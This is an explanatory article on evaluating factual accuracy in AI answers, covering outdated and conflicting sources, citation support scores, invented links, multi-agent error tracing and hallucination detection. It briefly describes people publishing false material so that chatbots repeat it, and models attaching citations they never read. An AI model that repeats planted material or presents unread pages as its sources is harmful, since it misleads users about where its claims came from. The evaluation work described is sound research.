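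These differences don't prove that opening pages prevents errors, since models may skip the pages on harder questions. A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about players' clubs. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of them when it had to find the right page among the search results, and it opened no pages in those 14 cases. When the researchers put the right page in the prompt, it endorsed none of the claims.

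Automatic checkers often work from snippets too. ElementCheck, built by Wang and colleagues, uses ten snippets by default. They also built a version that downloads the full text of five pages and selects the most relevant passages.

### Outdated pages

The page Luna cited was on PayPal's own website, so even an official source can be out of date. A model can also make mistakes when it has a current page. With the right Wikipedia article in the prompt, the small model qwen3-8b still accepted the player's old club in 8 of 49 cases. Walters and colleagues examined its internal calculations on similar prompts that contained both the old club and the current article. In the failures, the new club ranked higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

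Reference answers also become outdated. Hu, Singh and colleagues reviewed annotation errors in their test questions and found that 76% of the errors were answers that had since changed. In another 10%, the source page no longer supported the answer.

### Sources that conflict

Even when a search finds the right page, other pages can distract the model. To measure how often this happens, Hu, Singh and colleagues rerun each failed question with only the documents that contain the answer. If the model succeeds, they add the other search results back, and if it then fails, they attribute the failure to distraction. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, errors after retrieval were a bigger problem than failing to find the evidence, and distraction accounted for most of those errors.

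Some sources only appear to conflict. For example, one page may name a sound engineer as the person with the most Grammy awards for Album of the Year, while another names Taylor Swift. Both can be right, because the page about Swift counts only artists. A checker has to notice this difference, since choosing the more recent page would not resolve the conflict.

Other conflicts are real. For example, reputable websites give two different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. ElementCheck records an unresolved conflict as "not enough information", the same verdict it gives when it finds no useful evidence.

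### Copied errors

Several pages that agree are strong evidence only if their authors found the fact independently. Suppose each of three websites has a 10% chance of getting a date wrong. If their writers researched it separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two copied the third, it is still 10%.

Copying is hard to study because pages often omit the source of a fact. Hu, Singh and colleagues imitated it by creating documents that republish old claims. For example, the engineers Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea were tied with four Album of the Year wins each before February 2024. One test document repeats this outdated claim on an unreliable website with a 2026 date, so a model that chooses the newest page would accept it. In two earlier benchmarks, nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct one, so choosing the newest was enough to get the right answer.

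A model can retrieve reliable sources but few independent ones. In *WildSEEK*, GPT-5.4 retrieved the largest share of highly credible sources, but it drew on one-fifth to one-seventh as many websites as the other models.

People can also publish false material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Walters and colleagues warn that misleading text in a snippet may be enough, because a model may repeat it without opening the page. Fake news can end up in answers even if nobody aimed it at a chatbot. Full Fact received an answer from a Gemini model claiming that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and the links cited as evidence led to the sort of fake articles that the charity often debunks.

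### True facts with no supporting page

A checker can also fail to find evidence for a true claim. One test question is which country ranks highest for gender equality among the ten with the most mammography machines per person in the 2023 figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The answer is Finland. The OECD page opens with figures for 2022, and a reader has to click to see those for 2023. A checker that read only the page as it loaded returned "not found" for Finland's place in the top ten.

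In that case the evidence was online, but the checker couldn't reach it. Other facts, such as what someone's grandmother cooked on Sundays, may never have appeared online. A search can't distinguish an unpublished fact from a made-up one, so "no evidence found" is the right verdict for both.

### FineVerify

The Finland error comes from FineVerify, a method that Zhao and colleagues designed for questions with several requirements. A model first splits the question into separate requirements. It then searches for an answer and checks that answer against each requirement, with the verdict "supported", "not found" or "contradicted". The score is the share of requirements that the evidence supports:

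score = supported requirements / all requirements

If every requirement is supported, the process stops and returns the answer. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four times in the main experiments, and the process returns the highest-scoring answer. Questions in BrowseComp-Plus have about 13 requirements on average, and those in the other three benchmarks have three or four.

FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's average accuracy from 59.2% to 67.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 71.3% to 76.9%. It cost about $0.45 per question with GPT-5-mini, compared with $0.11 for a single attempt. FineVerify treats missing evidence strictly. When the researchers gave "not found" the same credit as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%.

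Human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 verdicts from GPT-5-mini (96.6%) and 142 of 148 from Gemini 3 Flash (95.9%). These figures make the checker look slightly better than it is, because most of the requirements were easy to confirm. Even wrong answers met many of them. GPT-5-mini marked 43% of the requirements for its wrong answers as supported, and Gemini 3 Flash marked 81%. To catch a wrong answer, the checker must notice the requirements that the answer fails. The reviewers judged that Gemini's five wrong answers failed 20 requirements, 4 of which the checker had marked as supported. For GPT-5-mini, it was 1 of 35. With five wrong answers per model, both rates are very uncertain.

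The reviewed answers also came from BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. When at least one of GPT-5-mini's attempts was right, FineVerify chose a right answer 99.2% of the time on that benchmark but 89.0% of the time on DeepSearchQA, which uses the live web. The same model proposes and checks the answers, so a false page can mislead it at both steps.

### Full Fact's test of chatbots

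In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published its articles on them. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models. After the article came out, the charity asked again. Its August 2026 analysis lists 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before publication and 6 after. Some entries cover several models that made the same mistake.

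Of the 33 earlier errors, 27 concerned images or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. All three answered correctly after Full Fact published its article. In other cases, some corrected answers cited Full Fact's work.

Five of the six later errors were repeats. For example, two Gemini models still treated an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. In the one new error, Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was mayor of New York.

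The corrections suggest that chatbots can use a fact-check once someone has published it. They are much weaker evidence of how the same models would handle a new false claim that no one has fact-checked yet. Testing only after publication would largely measure whether the model found the fact-check.

The 39 errors are a count rather than an error rate, and the companies objected to the method. Google said Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so fact-checks published after the original questions could have helped. OpenAI said the developer version differs from ordinary ChatGPT, and that using links to social media posts instead of the image or video files had affected the results.

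### What to record

A search-based verdict holds only for the pages available on the day of the search, so a careful evaluator records the search along with the verdict. For Luna's answer about PayPal, the record would look like this.

| Entry | PayPal example |
|---|---|
| Date of search | 8 August 2026 |
| Query | Chriss's name, "CEO" and "PayPal leadership", on paypal.com only |
| Pages opened | None of 18 |
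| Independent sources | None beyond the company's own website |
| Contrary evidence | Not sought |

The date lets a later reader tell an error from a fact that has since changed. Saving the search results also lets others repeat the check with the same evidence, as Walters and colleagues did when they gave every model the same list.

To judge whether sources are independent, the evaluator should trace each page's information to its origin and count the origins rather than the pages. The record should also note whether the answer cited any of the same pages. The evaluator should check separately whether those pages support the claim.

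Finding contrary evidence requires a separate search. A query for "PayPal chief executive 2026" can return pages that name someone else, whereas adding "Alex Chriss" favours pages that mention him. The evaluator should also keep looking after finding a supported answer. When Zhao and colleagues turned off FineVerify's early stopping, they found BrowseComp-Plus questions with more than one valid answer. One question asked for a book about a drug made from a flower, by an author whose collection a library had bought. Barbara Hodgson had written two books that met every requirement, but the reference answer listed only one.

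## Does a citation show that an answer is true?

A citation is good evidence for a claim only if it passes five tests. The examples below show how citations in an answer about George Harrison's first solo album could fail them.

| Test | What an evaluator does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Looks for the page or an archived copy | The model made up the web address |
| The link opens | Requests the page | The magazine has deleted its review |
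| The page is on the topic | Reads enough to see what it is about | The link leads to a review of another album |
| The page supports the claim | Compares the claim with the text | The page dates the album to 1968, but the answer says 1969 |
| The page is right | Compares the page with independent sources | A fan page misprints the year |

A program can do the link tests easily, but the last test is as hard as checking the claim without a citation. A citation can fail one test and still pass the next. For example, a page behind a paywall may support a claim even if the evaluator's program can't open it.

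When a page supports a statement, researchers call the relation between them "attribution". Rashkin and colleagues test for it by checking whether it is accurate to say "According to P, s", where P is the page and s is the statement. A statement can pass even if the model did not use the page when writing it.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Two scores summarise the support test for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of claims needing a citation whose cited pages support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Suppose a model makes six claims about Harrison, in this order.

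| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support it? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was the Beatles' lead guitarist | None | No page cited | Yes |
| He was born in Liverpool | None | No page cited | Yes |
| He was born on 25 February 1943 | List of musicians' birthdays | Yes | Yes |
| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* | Encyclopaedia entry on the album, magazine review | Yes, both do | Yes |
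| It came out in November 1969 | Fan page | Yes | No |
| He was 26 at the time | Encyclopaedia entry on the album | No, it gives 1968 | No |

Cited pages support three of the six claims, so recall is 50%. Four of the five citations support their claims, so precision is 80%. Four of the six claims are true (67%), but neither score measures this. The wrong release date raises both scores because the fan page supports it, while the two true claims without citations lower recall.

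Recall also depends on which claims need a citation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) have a language model decide this before they calculate recall. If the model decided that Harrison's role in the Beatles was common knowledge, recall would rise to three out of five, or 60%.

A system can raise its precision by citing less. If the Harrison answer dropped the citation for his age, precision would rise to 100%, but the age would still be wrong. Precision and recall can also differ widely in real systems. Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, and measured a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. Most of its citations were sound, but over a third of the claims that needed support lacked it.

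### Invented and dead links

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the pages cited by ten systems exist and open, using the systems' answers to the 100 research tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page. If the archive had a copy, they assumed the page was real but had since disappeared.

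Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's links were dead, and between 3.0% and 13.3% met this definition of invented. The mix varied among the ten systems, as four of them show.

| System | Links | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

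None of the dead links from GPT-4.1 and three other OpenAI models with search had an archived copy. This suggests that these models sometimes generated an address instead of copying it from a search result. But the samples were small, and GPT-4.1 had only about 18 dead links.

A real page that disappeared before anyone archived it also counts as invented. This error inflates the figures that Rao and colleagues call lower bounds. Other errors make the figures too low. For example, some websites show a working page for any address, so an invented link can appear to open.

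The first two systems in the table are deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Together, they invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of those eight models, so the higher combined rate reflects Gemini more than deep research agents in general.

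Rao and colleagues also collected 168,021 links from answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to experts' questions in 32 fields. About 8% of the links were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests a link and looks it up in a web archive, and let them use it to correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. It also doesn't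 read the pages, so it accepts any page that opens as a replacement for a dead link.

Invented links were already a known problem in early 2025. That March, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, for which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Grok-2. Researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

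The tools often guessed instead of declining to answer, and some made up links. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones, and a publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee correct citations. The Tow Center also counted citing a republished copy of an article as a fault. This is stricter than the support test, because a faithful copy supports the same claims as the original. The results describe early 2025 products and are now mainly of historical interest.

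### Working links that do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC also tested whether the pages that opened were relevant and supported the claims. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. A program then paired sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages, and a language model judged relevance and support. Six of the models scored as follows.

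| Model | Link opens | Page is on the topic | Passes the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models, but only 24% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

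Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the sentence. The judge failed a citation if the page contradicted the sentence, did not contain the fact or left the matter uncertain. GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, and some of the other 52.3% of its claims may have been true but cited the wrong page.

The method may also underestimate support. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences. In the Harrison answer, the list of birthdays would also have to support the claims about the Beatles and Liverpool. Four of seven pairs would then pass (57%), instead of four of five (80%). The judge also checks each page separately, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two cited pages can fail against both.

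The fact-check judge may also have been given too little of each page. Onweller and colleagues cut the page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance test, but they don't specify whether the fact check had the same limit. Their pseudocode passes the same page text to both tests, but the cut could happen inside the relevance test, leaving the fact check with the full page. A limit on the fact check could produce the pattern in the table, since the opening of a page usually shows its topic but may not include the date or number needed to check a claim.

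The researchers adjusted the fact-check judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found in *DeepFact* that unassisted specialists with doctoral-level training were only 60.8% accurate on test claims whose answers were known.

The number of questions is also unclear. The paper mentions 130, but the percentages it gives for questions that produced a cited report include 16.7%, 83.3% and 96.7%. These are possible with 30 questions, or a multiple of 30, but not with 130.

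### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also tested two models under seven limits on how many tool calls, such as searches, each model could make. These are the shares of citations that passed the fact check at five of those limits.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
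| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points from the lowest limit to the highest, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 22. At every limit, more than 92% of links opened and more than 92% of pages were on topic. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with many sources is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

More searching could also lower the score even if the model makes no more mix-ups. After reading fifty pages instead of two, a model may write fewer simple claims and more sentences that combine several sources. The scoring method penalises these sentences even when the cited pages jointly support them.

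The size of the decline is uncertain because the paper does not give the number of citations at each limit. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14 citations, and Claude's 80.0% could be as few as 4 out of 5. GPT-5.4's results also vary between experiments. It scored 47.7% in the main test, in which the leading models made 73 to 211 tool calls, but no more than 45.9% at any limit of 10 or more. The experiment is reasonable evidence that extra searching did not improve support, but weak evidence for a specific loss per search.

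### Why published figures differ

In 2025, Du and colleagues reported that cited pages supported the statements much more often. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the cited statements, merge duplicates and judge whether each page supported its statement. In a sample of 100 statement-page pairs, the model agreed with people on 96% of the supported pairs and 92% of the unsupported ones. Citation accuracy for the four deep research agents ranged from 78% for OpenAI's to 90% for Perplexity's.

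Rao and colleagues summarise the benchmark's results as 78% to 94%. That range includes ordinary models with search but leaves out three Perplexity models, which scored 39%, 49% and 74%. With those models included, the range is 39% to 94%.

Citation accuracy is a form of precision, so uncited claims don't count against it. Du and colleagues calculate it for each report, scoring reports without citations as zero, then average the reports equally. If one report's only citation is supported and another report has 50 supported citations out of 100, the average is 75%, although only 51 of the 101 citations are supported. A system can also score well with few citations. GPT-4.1 reached 87.8% with an average of 4.4 supported citations per report, while Gemini's agent reached 81.4% with an average of 111.

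Dead links may also inflate the score. On average, about 18.6% of the Gemini agent's citations failed the support test, and Rao and colleagues found that 18.5% of its links were dead. If dead links had counted as failures, nearly every working link would have had to support its claim. It seems more likely that the score excluded many dead links, or that some pages disappeared between the two studies. The comparison is rough because one study counted links and the other counted statement-link pairs.

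*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, reports "citation quality" of 42% to 65%. Experts wrote about 39 criteria for each of its 100 tasks. About five of these concerned citations, mainly to primary sources such as official documents. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The score is the total weight of the criteria a report meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, with a minimum of zero.

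Suppose three citation criteria are worth 10, 5 and 5 points, and a fourth subtracts 10 points for a fault. A report that meets only the first two and has the fault scores (10 + 5 − 10)/20, or 25%. *DRACO* also gives an unweighted pass rate, which would be two out of four, or 50%. A report could also lose points for citing accurate news stories instead of the original documents, even if the stories supported every claim.

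The score also depends on which model is the judge. The leading system's overall *DRACO* score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity's own system scored highest with all three judges, on tasks adapted from requests by Perplexity's users.

| Study | What counts as success | What it is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The page supports the statement | Cited statements, averaged by report | 39% to 94% |
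| Onweller and colleagues | The page supports the sentence | Sentences paired with pages, including some uncited sentences | 24% to 77% |
| *DRACO* | The report meets experts' citation criteria | Available points | 42% to 65% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | The cited pages support the sentence | Sentences that need a citation | 7% to 59% |

Under these rules, the Harrison answer would score 80% in the first row, 57% in the second and 50% in the last. Its *DRACO* score would depend on the experts' criteria. If the experts wanted the record label's own release notice, the five citations might earn no points.

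Both studies count missing support as a failure, so that doesn't explain why Onweller's figures are lower than Du's. The difference could come from how each study treats uncited sentences, a limit on page length, the judges or the systems tested. Running both methods on the same reports would help separate these causes. *DRBench Pro* (2026) cautions that comparisons between benchmarks have to allow for differences in settings, model versions and definitions.

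### Citations added after the answer

A page can support a claim without being where the claim came from. Some systems produce citations as they write, while others add them after the answer is written.

1. The model writes a closed-book answer.
2. A program splits the answer into claims and searches for each one.
3. The program attaches a page that supports the claim.

Suppose the model wrongly gives the release date of *Wonderwall Music* as November 1969. The program searches for that date, finds the fan page with the misprint, and cites it. The citation passes the support test, but it adds little evidence because the program was looking for a page that matched the answer. The reader sees the fan page and none of the pages that give 1968.

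A model can answer from its training and then pick a plausible link from its search results, so its citations are not a record of what it read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* examined about 14,000 conversations with models that could search. Gemini wrote 34% of its responses, and GPT-4o 24%, without explicitly fetching any online content. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per query but cited only three or four.

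Someone investigating why an answer is wrong needs to know whether the model wrote the claim before finding the source, because if it did, correcting the cited page may not change the model's next answer. The order doesn't matter to someone checking only whether the page supports the claim. A log of the pages the model opened can show that it wrote a claim before seeing the source. An evaluator who controls the search results can also change the date on a page and see whether the answer changes.

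### Tracing citation errors between agents

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, which are models with separate tasks. In AI-Q, a planner outlines the report, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Each handoff between agents can introduce an error into a fact or its citation.

In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues published a method for finding the agent responsible for an error. It compares a sentence with the material its agent received and looks for four kinds of error.

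| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes date the album to 1968, but the report says 1969 |
| Reliance on uncited input | The notes give 1968 without a source, and the report repeats it |
| Uncited output | The notes cite an encyclopaedia, but the report drops the citation |
| Insufficient citations | A sentence needs two of the cited pages, but the report cites only one |

The method traces an unsupported sentence in the final report by first checking the agent that wrote it. If that agent made none of these errors, the method checks the agent that supplied the information, and continues back until it finds an error or reaches the original page.

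Hirsch and colleagues applied this to AI-Q and two other open-source systems, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 research tasks. MS-Agent also has a reporter agent, which writes the chapters. The middle column below comes from a sample of each agent's own sentences, including some that did not appear in the final report.

| Agent | Its sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors traced to it |
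|---|---|---|
| AI-Q planner | 22.0% | None |
| AI-Q researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent researcher | 46.6% | None |
| MS-Agent reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit researcher | 50.0% | None |
| TrajectoryKit orchestrator | 92.5% | 100.0% |

The last column probably overstates the orchestrators' responsibility, because the search for an error runs backwards and stops at the first one. If a researcher supplies an invented date with a citation and the orchestrator drops the citation, the search attributes the error only to the orchestrator. This may partly explain why AI-Q's researcher made so many errors but was assigned so little of the responsibility.

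The systems also made different kinds of errors. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in the final report were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Some MS-Agent reports cited the reporter's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's citation recall was 7.1%, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent, yet the two scored similarly for report quality on DeepResearch Bench.

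The diagnoses are only moderately reliable. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, the method chose the same label as human annotators 76% of the time.

Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q. Replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors for recall were between three and four percentage points, so the gains in recall could be due to chance.

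### When the cited page is wrong

None of these support scores would catch the fan page's misprint. To do that, an evaluator has to check the claim against other sources.

Research systems that score lower on citations can score higher on factuality. *DREAM* (2026) scored the two separately for three open-source systems. Two of them, Smolagents Open Deep Research and Tongyi Deep Research, had citation scores below 5 because they rarely linked claims to sources, but they had the highest factuality scores. LangChain Open Deep Research had the lowest factuality score. The systems ran on different models, so this does not show that citing sources makes reports less accurate.

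*DeepResearchEval* (2026) describes a checker that covers both cited and uncited claims. It extracts statements such as dates and numbers, searches for outside evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. For the Harrison answer, such a checker could confirm the uncited claim about Liverpool and reject the 1969 release date if its search found a page without the misprint.

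## Can repeated sampling, token probabilities or a second model expose a wrong answer?

An evaluator with no reference answer or documents can still look for signs that an answer is a guess. The model may answer differently when asked again, or assign low probabilities to the words of its answer. A second model may also reject the answer. These signs expose many guesses, but they are much weaker when the model gives the same wrong answer with high probability each time.

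### Disagreement between samples

The software picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a temperature of 0 the software always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this variation to check encyclopaedia-style articles from GPT-3. One version of their method has four steps.

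1. The model writes an article at temperature 0.
2. It writes 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence of the first article, a language model judges whether each of the other 20 articles supports it.
4. Every "no" counts as 1, every "yes" as 0 and anything else as 0.5. The average is the sentence's score.

If 15 of the 20 articles fail to support a sentence about someone's birthplace, the sentence scores 0.75. A score near 1 suggests a hallucination, although an article that never mentions the birthplace also raises the score. People judged 73% of GPT-3's 1,908 sentences at least partly wrong, and SelfCheckGPT identified those sentences better than GPT-3's token probabilities did. GPT-3 is several generations old, but newer detectors use the same idea.

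Semantic entropy, the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how widely the meanings of the answers are spread. "Paris" and "It's Paris" use different words for the same answer, so the method first puts two answers in one group if each implies the other in the context of the question. It then calculates

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c, and the sum runs over all the groups. In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the samples in that group. Suppose a model answers a question about a film's director ten times, and the answers split 4/3/3 among three names. Then

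SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | 0.33 |
| Split 4/3/3 | 1.09 |
| All different | 2.30 |

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. If the model names the same wrong director ten times, it gets the same score as it would for correctly repeating a well-known fact.

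The grouping step can also cause false alarms. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, so it flagged a right answer. Long texts need an extra step, because a second biography may cover different facts from the first. The researchers turned each claim in a biography into questions, had GPT-4 answer every question three more times, and measured the entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

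### Token probabilities and second opinions

Token probabilities are available without repeating the question, if the company that runs the model discloses them. A model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", it is likely to spread the probability over many occupations, and the one it picks may well be wrong.

To score a sentence, an evaluator can take −ln p for each token, where p is the token's probability, and use either the average or the highest value. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.84 and the highest value is 2.30. The highest value is useful when a long sentence contains one doubtful date, which an average would dilute. Both scores can mislead when a right answer can be worded in many ways, because each wording then has a low probability. In another approach, called P(True), the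 evaluator asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "true".

An evaluator can show the question and answer to a second model, often called a judge, and ask it to rate the answer. A judge without search or documents can rely only on its training, so its rating is most useful when it has learned the fact correctly and the first model has not.

### Measuring a signal with AUROC

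Researchers usually compare such signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose three right answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC measures only how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. It doesn't give a cut-off for accepting an answer, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong still depends on how many were wrong to begin with.

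Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023 and earlier, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

### Which signal misses which error

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers into four types by whether they change between samples and whether their tokens have high probabilities.

| Type of error | Sampled answers | Token probability | Signals that should catch it |
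|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Different | High | Sampling, second model |
| Entrenched | Same | High | Second model only |
| Confabulation | Different | Low | All three |
| Knotted | Same | Low | Token probability, second model |

Entrenched errors are repeated confident errors. A second model can catch one only if it does not share the mistake.

Chauhan tested 15 ways of scoring confidence in short answers from three models, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. The sampling methods used five answers per question. The judges were the three models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each figure below is the AUROC of the best method of its kind.

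| Questions | Model | Sampling | Token probability | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| PopQA (obscure and popular subjects) | Llama-3-8B | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| PopQA (obscure and popular subjects) | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
| Unanswerable questions | Llama-3-8B | 0.587 | 0.502 | 0.578 |
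| Unanswerable questions | GPT-4o | 0.499 | 0.483 | 0.528 |
| Unanswerable questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.528 |

On TriviaQA, the best error-detection score was 0.844 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.675 for GPT-4o. Chauhan attributes the gap to larger models making proportionally more entrenched errors. That may be true of trivia, but GPT-4o's errors on PopQA were easier to detect than Llama's, so larger models' errors are not always harder to detect.

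On unanswerable questions, no signal or weighted combination of signals did much better than guessing. The models made up answers to between 88% and 93% of these questions, usually without signs of doubt. GPT-4o's P(True) score had an AUROC of only 0.331, so its made-up answers tended to score higher than its appropriate refusals. These figures are imprecise because so few responses were right (36 out of 500 for Llama). Chauhan suggests sending such questions to a search tool, or declining them, before calculating any confidence score.

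The evidence for the four types is weaker than the evidence that the signals fail. Chauhan defined the types with cut-offs on the same sampling and probability scores that the study was evaluating, so any error on which the two signals disagree counts as drift or knotted, whatever caused it. Judges provide a fairer test because their ratings did not define the types. On Llama's wrong answers to PopQA, 72% of the disagreements between the judge and the sampling method were about answers classed as repeated, which fits the theory.

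Two other results from Chauhan do not add support. Chauhan classed about 72% of GPT-4o's responses to unanswerable questions as entrenched, but the sampling method behind that label gave practically every response the same score, so it could not distinguish repeated answers from varying ones. Chauhan also reports that questions about popular subjects mostly produced the entrenched pattern. But the popular, obscure and intermediate groups together contain 499 of the 500 questions, so they must include right answers, and a confident, repeated answer about a famous person is often correct.

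The scores in the table are also slightly too high, because Chauhan picked the best of several methods after seeing the results. All the questions had short answers, and the three models that answered them date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may have a different mix of errors.

### How much harder are repeated errors to detect?

Darshan and colleagues (2026) tested repeated and varying errors separately in *The Detectability Gap*. They took questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and asked four small models each question three times. If none of a model's three answers contained the reference answer, they counted the question as a hallucination. They called the error repeated if at least two answers agreed, and varying if all three differed. In one repeated error, a model answered all three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays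 baseball.

When the wrong answers varied between samples, disagreement separated them from right answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. When the same wrong answer recurred, the AUROC was 0.34 to 0.55, close to guessing. These results are partly circular, because agreement between the answers both defined the groups and served as the detector.

To reduce the circularity, Darshan and colleagues kept the groups fixed and compared the full responses instead of the extracted answers. The AUROC for repeated errors was still 0.13 to 0.29 lower when they measured shared words and 0.08 to 0.26 lower when they measured similarity of meaning. The gap appeared in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a stricter test, they sampled one model 18 times on 50 questions from each dataset, using half of the samples to define the groups and the other half to test detection. The gap remained clear on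 TriviaQA and HotpotQA but nearly disappeared on PopQA.

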